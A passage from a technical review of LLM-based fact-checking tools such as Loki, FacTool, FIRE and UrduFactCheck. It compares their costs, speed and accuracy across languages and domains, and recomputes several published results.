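| Completion tokens | 818 ± 565 | 283 ± 212 |
| Seconds | 8.32 ± 8.17 | 12.38 ± 46.84 |

Loki used about three times as many tokens as FacTool but took a third less time on average. Li and colleagues attribute the speed to Loki's efficient parallel design.

FacTool's standard deviation is almost four times its mean, which suggests that a few very slow claims raised the average. For example, if one claim in 115 took eight and a half minutes and the others took 8 seconds each, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the published ones. In that case, FacTool would usually be as fast as Loki, and a time limit on stuck requests would remove most of the difference in their average times. Li and colleagues do not report medians, which would show whether FacTool is usually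 as fast.

### Design, model price and search price

In the OpenFactCheck paper, Wang and colleagues ran FacTool and Factcheck-GPT on 765 claims from FacTool-QA and FELM-WK. Their table labels the second checker "Factcheck-Bench", but the text makes clear that it is Factcheck-GPT.

| | FacTool | Factcheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Model cost | $12.20 | $26.60 |
| Search service | Serper, $0.001 per search | SerpAPI, $0.015 per search |
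| Search cost | $2.50 | $13.30 |
| Total per claim | $0.019 | $0.052 |
| Hours | 0.49 | 7.67 |

Factcheck-GPT cost almost three times as much as FacTool, mainly because it used more expensive services. Its search bill covers about 890 searches, compared with 2,500 for FacTool. At Serper's price, those 890 searches would have cost $0.89 instead of $13.30.

The difference in model bills similarly reflects the choice of model, GPT-4 for Factcheck-GPT and GPT-3.5 for FacTool. Wang and colleagues put the price of the cheapest GPT-4 model at 20 times that of GPT-3.5, yet Factcheck-GPT's bill was only about twice FacTool's, so it must have used far fewer tokens. When Xie and colleagues ran both checkers on the same model, Factcheck-GPT's model bill was about 14% lower, so its design is not especially expensive.

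Factcheck-GPT is slower than FacTool because it waits for each step to finish, while FacTool works on several requests at once. It took 15.7 times as long as FacTool in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long in Xie and colleagues'. Li and colleagues cite the 15.7 figure as the normal difference between sequential and parallel checkers, though it comes from a single comparison in which the model and the search service also differed.

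Dividing total time by the number of claims shows how little the timings agree across papers. The last column is for GPT-4o.

| Seconds per claim | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 2.3 | 12.4 | 18.8 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 36.1 | – | 27.4 |
| SAFE | – | – | 29.8 |
| Loki | – | 8.3 | – |
| FIRE | – | – | 8.4 |

FacTool's time varies by a factor of eight, so the nearly identical times for Loki and FIRE do not mean that the two are equally fast. The model, the load on its provider and the number of claims checked in parallel can all affect the time. The comparison between FIRE and SAFE is more reliable because Xie and colleagues timed both, and FIRE was about three and a half times as fast with either model.

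Wang and colleagues also estimate that checking 100 responses with FacTool and GPT-3.5 costs about $30. At $0.02 per claim, that implies 15 claims per response. The responses in their evaluation of language models averaged about five to nine claims, so checking 100 of them would cost $10 to $17.

### Prices in late 2026

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which these tests used, on 14 January 2027. It recommends replacing both with GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model.

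Model prices can change within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI calls the new prices permanent, meaning they are not an introductory offer.

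Search prices have barely changed. SerpApi's *Simple Pricing* lists 5,000 searches a month for $75, still $0.015 each, and about $0.006 each on a plan with 250,000 searches. CostBench's *All Serper Plans & Pricing* lists Serper at $1 per 1,000 searches for small customers and $0.30 for the largest, as of September 2026.

These prices make it possible to update Loki's cost per claim. The calculation assumes that:

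- Loki and FacTool still use the number of searches and tokens that Li and colleagues measured.
- The user pays standard rates, without OpenAI's half-price tiers or its discount for repeated prompt text.
- Each search costs $0.001 with Serper or $0.015 with SerpApi.
- The claims are ready to check, as they were in the test, so splitting a text would cost extra.

With GPT-6 Luna and Serper, Loki's cost per claim is:

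6,518 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 + 818 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 + 4.2 × $0.001 ≈ $0.0053

The table repeats this for two stronger models. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Astra at $8 and $40.

| Model | Loki, Serper | Loki, SerpApi | FacTool, Serper | FacTool, SerpApi |
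|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.005 | $0.064 | $0.004 | $0.053 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.025 | $0.084 | $0.010 | $0.059 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.089 | $0.148 | $0.030 | $0.079 |

Checking a text with 20 claims in Loki would therefore cost about 11 cents with Luna and Serper, or $1.78 with Astra and Serper. These estimates cover only cost because nobody has published Loki's accuracy with any of these models.

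The number of output tokens is the least certain assumption, because newer models may write long reasoning before they answer. If Luna wrote five times as many tokens as GPT-4o did, Loki's cost with Serper would rise from $0.0053 to $0.0069 per claim. The same increase with Astra would more than double the cost, from $0.089 to $0.22.

At Serper's price, searches make up about 80% of Loki's cost with Luna but only 5% with Astra. Searching only when the model is unsure, as FIRE does, therefore saves the largest share of the total cost when the model is cheap. At $0.001 per search and the search rate FIRE had with GPT-4o-mini, the searches for 1,000 claims would cost about $0.34, compared with $5 for SAFE. Xie and colleagues do not publish token counts, so FIRE's model cost cannot be updated in the same way.

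A developer could also replace Serper with the web search built into OpenAI's models. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, ten times Serper's price, and bills the text of the results as additional tokens, according to its September 2026 price list. At 4.2 searches per claim, the searches alone would cost about $0.04.

Search plans can limit speed as well as add to the cost. SerpApi's $75 plan allows 1,000 searches an hour, enough for Loki to check about 240 claims, or one every 15 seconds. That is almost twice the average time per claim that Li and colleagues measured.

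## Use in languages other than English

The published accuracy tests of Loki and FIRE cover only English. Loki also supports Chinese, but Li and colleagues give no accuracy figures for Chinese. They say that developers can add other languages by changing the prompts and doing a little testing, and they provide a guide for this.

New prompts let a checker work in another language, but they don't give it more pages to search. Ahmad and colleagues note that about 232 million people speak Urdu, yet less than 0.5% of online content is in the language. UrduFactCheck, their set of Urdu plug-ins for OpenFactCheck, is therefore a good test of how a checker performs when evidence is scarce.

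A checker can fail in languages other than English because it finds no suitable page, a translation changes the meaning, or the verifier misjudges good evidence. The Urdu results combine these failures, but studies of other languages help to separate them.

### The Urdu test data

Ahmad and colleagues created UrduFactBench by translating three English test sets, Factcheck-Bench, FacTool-QA and BingCheck, into Urdu. It has 749 true and 257 false claims, with the same numbers from each set as in the FIRE paper. GPT-4o produced the first translations, one native speaker corrected them, and another checked the corrected versions. A separate dataset, UrduFactQA, has 4,926 translated questions for testing language models.

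### Searching in Urdu, English or both

UrduFactCheck writes two kinds of query for each claim. One is a question that leaves out the disputed fact, such as "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", and the other states the claim directly. It has three retrievers. One searches in Urdu, one uses translation to search in English, and one starts with the Urdu search and falls back to the translated one.

In fallback mode, for a query *q* and a minimum number of snippets τ, the evidence is:

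R(q, τ) = E_ur, if |E_ur| ≥ τ; E_ur ∪ E_en-ur, otherwise

E_ur is the set of Urdu snippets, |E_ur| is the number of snippets in it, and E_en-ur is the English evidence translated into Urdu. With τ set to 5, three Urdu snippets about the Eiffel Tower would trigger an English search. The rule depends only on the number of snippets, not their relevance, so five snippets about ticket prices would not trigger one.

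Ahmad and colleagues tried τ values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the Urdu version of Factcheck-Bench, using GPT-4o-mini. F1 rose as τ increased to 5, fell at 7 and rose again at 9, while the cost increased. They chose 5 as the default.

They say the dip in F1 at a threshold of 7 is not noise and suggest that higher thresholds bring in loosely related snippets. But this doesn't explain why F1 recovered at 9, and they report no repeated runs that would rule out chance.

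### How much accuracy drops in Urdu

Since the Urdu claims are translations, their results can be compared roughly with FIRE's English results. The table shows results for FacTool-QA with GPT-4o.

| Checker | True claims recognised | False claims caught | F1, true | F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, English | 88% | 71% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| UrduFactCheck, Urdu search | 63% | 63% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
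| UrduFactCheck, translated search | 70% | 75% | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The main problem in Urdu is that UrduFactCheck rejects too many true claims. With translated search, it caught slightly more false claims than FIRE did in English, but it wrongly rejected about 53 of the 177 true claims, compared with FIRE's 21. On Factcheck-Bench with GPT-4o-mini, FIRE recognised 84% of the true claims in English, while UrduFactCheck with the fallback recognised 48% in Urdu.

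The tests of FIRE and UrduFactCheck differ in more than language. Unlike FIRE, UrduFactCheck follows a fixed search plan. The two also use different prompts and ran their searches at different times.

FacTool allows a closer comparison because researchers have run it with GPT-4o on BingCheck in both languages. In English, its F1 scores were 0.68 for true claims and 0.56 for false claims. In Urdu, they were 0.60 and 0.50. This drop is much smaller than FIRE's, although FacTool also scored lower than FIRE in English.

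The choice of claims probably favours translated search. The original datasets came from English questions and answers, so English pages are likely to cover their subjects better than Urdu pages do. Claims from Pakistani local news might give a different result.

### Does translated search always help?

Ahmad and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusions that translation consistently improves results and that every version of UrduFactCheck beats FacTool and the constant baselines. The table gives F1 for true claims, F1 for false claims, and the total cost of the model and searches.

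| Checker | Model | FacTool-QA | BingCheck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.50 | $6.24 |
| Urdu search | GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.54 | $6.48 |
| Fallback, τ = 5 | GPT-4o | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.52 | $7.64 |
| Translated search | GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.50 | $11.10 |
| FacTool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.52 | $1.43 |
| Urdu search | GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.48 | $1.46 |
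| Fallback, τ = 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.59 | $1.61 |
| Translated search | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.60 | $1.84 |

Translated search gave a higher F1 than Urdu search for true claims in all four cases and for false claims in three. The exception was BingCheck with GPT-4o, where translated search gave correct verdicts on more true claims (55% instead of 41%) but fewer false ones (67% instead of 86%).

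The fallback made almost no difference with GPT-4o, and with GPT-4o-mini it clearly helped only on BingCheck. Fully translated search scored at least as well as the default fallback in seven of the eight comparisons and cost only 23 cents more with GPT-4o-mini, so there is little reason to prefer the fallback on these claims.

FacTool, which has no special support for Urdu, scored higher than some versions of UrduFactCheck. On BingCheck with GPT-4o, FacTool had F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.50, compared with 0.53 and 0.49 for the fallback version with τ set to 7, and 0.54 and 0.49 with τ set to 9.

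FacTool's printed scores for FacTool-QA look wrong. They imply that FacTool with GPT-4o accepted about 29 false claims and caught another 33, but the dataset has only 56 false claims. The fallback scores on this dataset for GPT-4o with τ set to 9 are also suspicious, because all six match those for GPT-4o-mini with τ set to 7.

The paper also swaps precision and recall for the "always true" and "always false" baselines. On FacTool-QA, it gives "always true" a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.76, which should be the other way round.

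Swapping them does not affect F1, but the paper's baseline F1 scores for BingCheck are wrong. It repeats the same scores, 0.86 for "always true" and 0.39 for "always false", although BingCheck has a larger share of false claims. The correct scores are 0.83 and 0.46. Every version of UrduFactCheck beats "always false" on false claims, but none beats "always true" on true claims.

Performance also depends on the model. On the Urdu version of Factcheck-Bench, GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 for false claims, at 0.54. Mistral 7B scored 0.40, the same as a baseline that labels every claim false.

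### Scoring language models in Urdu

Ahmad and colleagues also used UrduFactCheck, with translated search and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, to score twelve language models on UrduFactQA. GPT-4o and o4-mini did best, with up to 46% of their claims labelled true. Open models often scored below 25%, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model was the best of them.

These percentages are probably too low, because the checker recognised only 58% of the true claims in FacTool-QA and 55% of those in BingCheck. At these rates, even a model that made no mistakes would score below 60%. Using the FacTool-QA error rates, a score of 46% would mean that about 67% of the model's claims were true. Using the BingCheck rates, it would mean about 79%. These estimates are only illustrative, because error rates can change with the questions and the way answers are split into claims.

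### What caused the errors in Urdu

Ahmad and colleagues examined 180 wrong verdicts to find out what caused them, taking 20 from each search mode on each of the three datasets. The table gives totals across the datasets.

| Cause | Urdu search | Translated search | Fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor evidence | 29 | 20 | 10 | 59 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 16 | 15 | 18 | 49 |
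| Wrong parametric knowledge | 8 | 10 | 13 | 31 |
| Expert knowledge needed | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| Unclear or debatable claim, or overly strict reasoning | 4 | 9 | 8 | 21 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

Poor evidence was the most common cause of errors, and it accounted for a smaller share when the checker could also search in English. The table shows shares of equal-sized samples, so it does not show how many errors each mode made. The fallback had the fewest evidence errors in its sample, but with GPT-4o its overall scores were about the same as those of Urdu search.

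The analysis has no category for mistranslation, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that translation can change the meaning of a claim or its evidence. Some errors listed under poor evidence or reasoning may therefore have been caused by mistranslation.

### When search is the problem

Giving the verifier the right pages is one way to isolate search failures. In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) did this with 5,006 claims about India. They translated the English claims into Telugu, a language of southern India, and had native speakers correct the translations. The table shows F1 scores for two of the models they tested.

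| Evidence | Llama 3 70B, English | Llama 3 70B, Telugu | Llama 3 8B, English | Llama 3 8B, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Basic retrieval | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Retrieval with rewritten queries and reranking | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Text from known source pages, in English | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

When given the right pages, the larger model did nearly as well in Telugu as in English, even though the pages were in English. Its main problem in Telugu was therefore a lack of good evidence. The smaller model improved very little in Telugu with these pages, so it had trouble using the evidence.

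The retrieval results are weaker evidence about web search, because Chikkala and colleagues asked a small language model to supply documents for each claim and added news feeds, and the documents were often unsuitable. The known source pages may also make the task too easy, since nearly all the false claims came from fact-checking websites, whose articles usually state the verdict.

A similar caveat applies to *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which compared snippets with full pages on the multilingual X-FACT claims. Its method, also called SEEK, divides each page where the subject seems to change. It compares the meaning of the three sentences before each possible break with that of the three after it, then splits the page at the points where they differ most.

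The table shows macro-F1 for a Llama model trained on X-FACT claims. The "new sources" claims are in languages that appear in the training data, while the "new languages" claims are not.

| Evidence | Familiar sources | New sources | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Full pages, split by length | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Full pages, split by SEEK | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
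| Same, with everything translated into English | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Full pages helped far more here than in ElementCheck's English tests, where they did worse than snippets. One likely reason is that many of the X-FACT pages are fact-checking articles, whose full text contains a verdict that a snippet may leave out. A checker working on a new claim would not have such an article.

Translation into English made little difference in languages the model had trained on, but it helped in new ones. For the other two models that Kumar and colleagues tested, macro-F1 in new languages rose from 0.24 and 0.27 to 0.37. The researchers also changed the model that selects passages, so translation may not account for the whole gain.

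Once a checker has the right document, it still has to find the relevant sentences. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this step in ten African languages, scoring each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the relevant sentences. On health documents translated from English, the best method averaged 0.41 in the African languages, compared with up to 0.79 in English.

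The best average was higher on news and cultural articles written in each language, where BM25 averaged 0.54 and reached 0.80 in Shona. The best English score on these articles was 0.76. These results suggest that tests based on translated English documents may make search in other languages look worse than it is. But the subjects also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

### When the verifier is the problem

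In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. Shah gave the models a fact-checking article for each claim, after removing sentences that revealed the verdict. Shah also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English with GPT-4o-mini.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
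| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

The models had the evidence, so the low Greek and Romanian scores cannot be due to search. Translation helped Llama much more than Qwen, which was already better in both languages.

The test doesn't measure how often the models reject true claims, because it contains no claims labelled "supported". Shah counted only the verdict "refuted" as correct, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get a perfect score. Translation may just have made the models more willing to reject claims, which would be a disadvantage in Urdu, where checkers already reject too many true claims.

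The German figures also do not fit the description of the test. Llama's 70.5% corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, but only 109 German claims have the label "refuted".

Some verification failures stem more from the prompt than from the language. Most of the open models that Azime and colleagues tested scored about 33% in African languages, no better than guessing among three labels, even though they had the source document. Pointing out the relevant sentences did not consistently help. But adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted for African languages, from 34% to as much as 77%. A developer who translates Loki's prompts should therefore test different examples before attributing failures to the model.

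FIRE sometimes answers from the model's memory, which is riskier in languages other than English, though how much riskier depends heavily on the model. Without evidence, Llama 3 70B did far worse in Telugu than in English in the study by Chikkala and colleagues, but the newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.75 in English and 0.71 in Telugu.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models without search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B declined 10% and was 63% accurate. If FIRE's model declined a claim in this way, its reply would be neither a verdict nor a search query, so the program would need a rule to start a search.

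### When translation or transcription is the problem

Translation can introduce an error even when the search and the evidence are good. In one Telugu example from Chikkala and colleagues, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, opened bridges built by "BRO", a government road-building agency. The model took "BRO" to mean "brother" and replied that the minister, not his brother, had opened them.

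Chikkala and colleagues had another language model sort the errors by cause. It labelled 8.6% of the Telugu claims as having translation errors with basic retrieval, but only 0.3% with the known source pages. These figures are approximate because people checked only 50 classifications in each language.

Small changes to evidence can reduce accuracy more than irrelevant text does. When Shah altered details in the sentences most relevant to the German claims, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 30.5%. Replacing sentences with unrelated ones lowered it only to 66.8%. Both tests changed 40% of the affected sentences. Shah did not test translation errors, but a mistranslated name or date could mislead a verifier in the same way.

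Loki also accepts speech, which adds a transcription step. Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRILOGUE* with artificial podcast dialogues in English, Russian and Kazakh. They trained a verifier for each language, which judged claims using sentences retrieved from a known article.

| Language | Word error rate of transcripts | False-class F1, original text | False-class F1, transcripts |
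|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Russian | 12% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Kazakh | 68% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The verifier did as well in Kazakh as in Russian when given the original text. The large drop came from the transcripts, which were equally poor for human recordings and computer-generated speech. Better speech recognition would therefore help more in this case than a better fact-checker.

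## Use in other domains and on research reports

Most of the claims tested so far are about general knowledge. Claims about medicine, climate or research findings can be harder to check, because the evidence may be in specialist sources, use different words from the claim or be spread over several documents.

Of the three tools, only FIRE seems to have published tests on claims from specialist fields. Li and colleagues tested Loki on general knowledge. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, mentions OpenFactCheck as related work but argues that general benchmarks like it lack the detail medicine requires.

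### Nine models on four datasets

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine models on these datasets:

| Dataset | Claims | Documents to search |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 5,783 real-world claims from fact-checking sites | 32,818 web documents |
| SciFact | 1,409 biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 research abstracts |
| ClimateCheck | 3,199 climate claims from social media | 394,269 research abstracts |
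| ClimateFEVER | 1,535 real-world climate claims, each paired with five Wikipedia sentences | 5,240 Wikipedia pages |

The possible labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER also have one for conflicting evidence.

The models range from random guessing to AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the winner and runner-up of a 2025 fact-checking competition based on AVeriTeC. The table gives macro-F1 scores and omits a second logistic regression and a second small language model, which scored broadly the same as the ones shown.

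| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression | None | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer | None | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieved | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
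| Llama 3.1 70B | Retrieved | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | Retrieved | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | Retrieved | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY came first on three datasets but scored below random guessing on ClimateCheck. The best model there was Longformer, a small language model trained on ClimateCheck claims without evidence. Logistic regression, which only weighs the words in a claim, did almost as well. Both probably learned which wording tends to go with which label in this dataset, so their scores don't show that they can check new claims.

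The ranking also depends on the measure. On ClimateFEVER, AIC CTU had slightly higher accuracy than SANCTUARY (45.2% against 44.6%) but lower macro-F1. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY was more accurate, but AIC CTU scored much higher on the competition's official measure (0.54 against 0.22), which also requires evidence similar to what the annotators found.

Some of the ClimateCheck scores may be wrong. The F1 scores for the separate labels in the paper's appendix average 0.51 for SANCTUARY, not the reported 0.31, and 0.50 for Llama 70B with evidence, not the reported 0.32. If the appendix is right, SANCTUARY did better than guessing and evidence helped Llama 70B slightly, though logistic regression still beats both.

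### What gold evidence changes

Usmanova and colleagues also gave the two Llama models gold evidence in place of search results, which raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. The table lists these gains beside the share of relevant documents that a keyword search ranked in its top five.

| Dataset | Relevant documents found | Gain, Llama 8B | Gain, Llama 70B | Typical search problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
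| AVeriTeC | 13% | 16 points | 14 points | Evidence scattered over several documents |
| SciFact | 22% | 19 points | 18 points | Different technical terms for the same thing |
| ClimateCheck | 8% | 14 points | 15 points | Informal claims, formal abstracts |
| ClimateFEVER | 14% | 20 points | 22 points | Several passages needed for one verdict |

The keyword method, TF-IDF, is similar to BM25. It can miss an abstract about a drug that "suppresses" tumour growth when the claim uses the word "inhibits". A post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares almost no words with the research on ice loss.

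Loki and FIRE may handle such claims better, because a language model writes their queries and can replace slang with scientific terms. Better-worded queries help less with ClimateFEVER, where annotators typically used two to five Wikipedia passages per claim. For example, the verifier had to combine two passages to check that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average.

The gains from gold evidence are probably larger than any real search could achieve. AVeriTeC's gold evidence consists of questions and answers written by annotators, and Pavlíček and colleagues point out that an answer can state the fact-checker's conclusion. The verifier would have more work to do with a web page containing the same facts.

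A verifier can do badly even with gold evidence. Using small collections built from annotators' evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues' 9B model judged 65 of 100 AVeriTeC claims correctly. Always answering "refuted" would have got 66 right, though it would have missed every true claim.

Some of the model's errors came from rules meant to prevent unsupported verdicts. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Without these rules, accuracy on AVeriTeC would have been 71%.

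### When evidence makes a model less accurate

Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on small samples from two of the datasets to see whether a stronger model would cope better with poor search results. They also built a "FIRE-style" agent that could request a second search.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
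| FIRE-style agent | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With one search, Opus judged 27 fewer AVeriTeC claims correctly than it did from memory. It would probably have done better by always answering "refuted", the label on nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims.

Poor evidence can override a model's correct knowledge. For example, when the evidence is irrelevant, a model that follows its instructions answers "not enough information" even though it knows the answer. If a prompt asks whether a page about ticket prices supports the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, "not enough information" is a reasonable reply, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

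The evidence may also look relevant but concern something else. One AVeriTeC claim was that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search found a 70% figure from a different part of the trial, and the model under test labeled the true claim false.

The first problem probably explains much of Opus's drop. The published prompt for the Llama models defines "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. Usmanova and colleagues found that language models often overused this label when the evidence was only loosely related. They do not break down Opus's errors by label, so this explanation is a guess.

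Search quality cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 70B also received weak keyword results on AVeriTeC and its accuracy still rose from 64.0% to 70.8%. Opus may have been stricter than Llama in following the instruction to rely on the evidence.

Opus's score from memory may also be unusually high. AVeriTeC dates from 2023 and uses published fact-checks, some of which may have been in Opus's training data. Memory would be less reliable for new claims.

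### How the FIRE-style agent differs from FIRE

| | FIRE | FIRE-style agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Google | Fixed document collection |
| Search method | Queries written by the model | Keyword matching |
| Evidence before the first decision | None | Results of a first search |
| Later searches | Up to a set maximum | One |
| Verdicts | True or false | Three or four labels |

The timing of the evidence probably matters most. FIRE would have let Opus judge easy claims without searching, which worked well on AVeriTeC. The FIRE-style agent seems to have given Opus search results first, so poor results could affect its verdicts even on claims it could have judged correctly without them.

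Opus ran a second search on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims, although a single search per claim had led to 39 wrong verdicts. This may be partly because the model could answer "not enough information" instead of searching again. FIRE has no such label, so an unsure model has to keep searching until it reaches the limit.

The samples are too small to show whether the second search helped. Compared with a single search, the agent judged six more AVeriTeC claims correctly and two fewer ClimateCheck claims. Gold evidence led to only four more correct verdicts than memory on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck. But the 27-claim drop after one search is far too large to be chance.

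Live web search gave a very different result on AVeriTeC. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without search on six datasets. It cites FIRE but did not test it. The table shows accuracy for GPT-5.4, which used its provider's search tool, and for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that searched through Serper and could open pages.

| Dataset | GPT-5.4, memory | GPT-5.4, search | Qwen3-8B, memory | Qwen3-8B, search |
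|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC: real-world claims | 53.4% | 77.0% | 48.0% | 57.8% |
| QuanTemp++: numbers and dates | 44.1% | 65.2% | 35.5% | 49.9% |
| ClaimPlus: recent claims | 51.3% | 66.9% | 33.8% | 55.0% |
| SciFact: biomedical research | 79.3% | 79.3% | 52.7% | 68.6% |
| Climate-FEVER: climate | 48.6% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| HealthFC: health | 61.5% | 55.9% | 40.5% | 30.0% |

GPT-5.4 gained most on AVeriTeC, where Opus had lost most. GPT-5.4's search tool may have found the fact-checking articles that the labels were based on. Wang, Qiu and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites and pages newer than the claim when they tested Qwen, and its accuracy on AVeriTeC still rose by almost ten points. The drop with Opus is therefore weak evidence of how FIRE would perform with Google.

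Searching the live web lowered both models' accuracy on climate and health claims, so better access to documents is not enough to check these claims reliably.

### FIRE on biomedical claims

*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) compares FIRE with the paper's own checker, BioCheck Agent. The version of FIRE in this comparison is closer to the original than the one in the test with Opus. It wrote its own Google queries, received snippets from the top three results for each query and ran for at most five steps. It also kept the rule that ends the search when queries or results become too similar.

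BioCheck Agent searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It can search up to five times, getting the titles and abstracts of up to five papers each time, and writes a short report with its verdict. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5.2 and with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

| Checker | SciFact, GPT-5.2 | HealthFC, GPT-5.2 | SciFact, Qwen | HealthFC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 66.5% | 60.9% | 59.2% | 50.2% |
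| FIRE | 82.7% | 74.0% | 81.2% | 71.9% |
| BioCheck Agent | 81.2% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| BioCheck Agent, trained | – | – | 90.1% | 77.4% |

FIRE was slightly more accurate than the untrained BioCheck Agent in all four comparisons, even though it relies on Google snippets, which might miss specialist evidence. With GPT-5.2, the difference was about three claims on SciFact and five on HealthFC.

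The test also favours FIRE because it includes only claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". FIRE must choose one of these, while the other checkers could also answer "not enough information", which always counted as wrong. When BioCheck Agent gave a verdict with GPT-5.2, it was right slightly more often than FIRE, with an average precision of 89% against 86%. Precision from memory alone was 84%, so part of FIRE's gain over memory may come from having to answer.

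FIRE may have had another advantage on HealthFC, because the dataset comes from published fact-checking articles that a Google search could find but a PubMed search could not. Wang, Ma and Ni do not mention blocking these articles.

FIRE's lack of a third label would greatly reduce its accuracy on the full HealthFC dataset. The published percentages are consistent with 327 claims in this test and 750 in the one by Wang, Qiu and colleagues. The other 423 claims, more than half of the dataset, therefore seem to be the ones with missing or conflicting evidence. FIRE would get all of them wrong, and its accuracy with GPT-5.2 would fall from 74% to about 32%.

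The trained version of BioCheck Agent did best. Wang, Ma and Ni trained Qwen on SciFact claims, rewarding it for correct verdicts and good evidence and penalising invented sources or quotations. On SciFact, average recall rose from 80% to 90%, but precision rose only from 89% to 91%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving fewer claims undecided, which helps in a test where every claim has a definite answer.

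Some medical claims are difficult even when the search works. For the claim that azo food dyes cause attention deficit disorder and hyperactivity in children, the untrained agent cited a meta-analysis of 15 trials that found an effect and a trial of 130 children in Hong Kong that found none. It concluded that the effect was too inconsistent and answered "refuted", but the gold label is "supported". The verifier has to weigh the studies against each other, and a snippet from either one alone could lead to a confident verdict.

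Cao and colleagues also tested MERMAID on SciFact, but they compared it with other systems and not with FIRE.

### Long research reports

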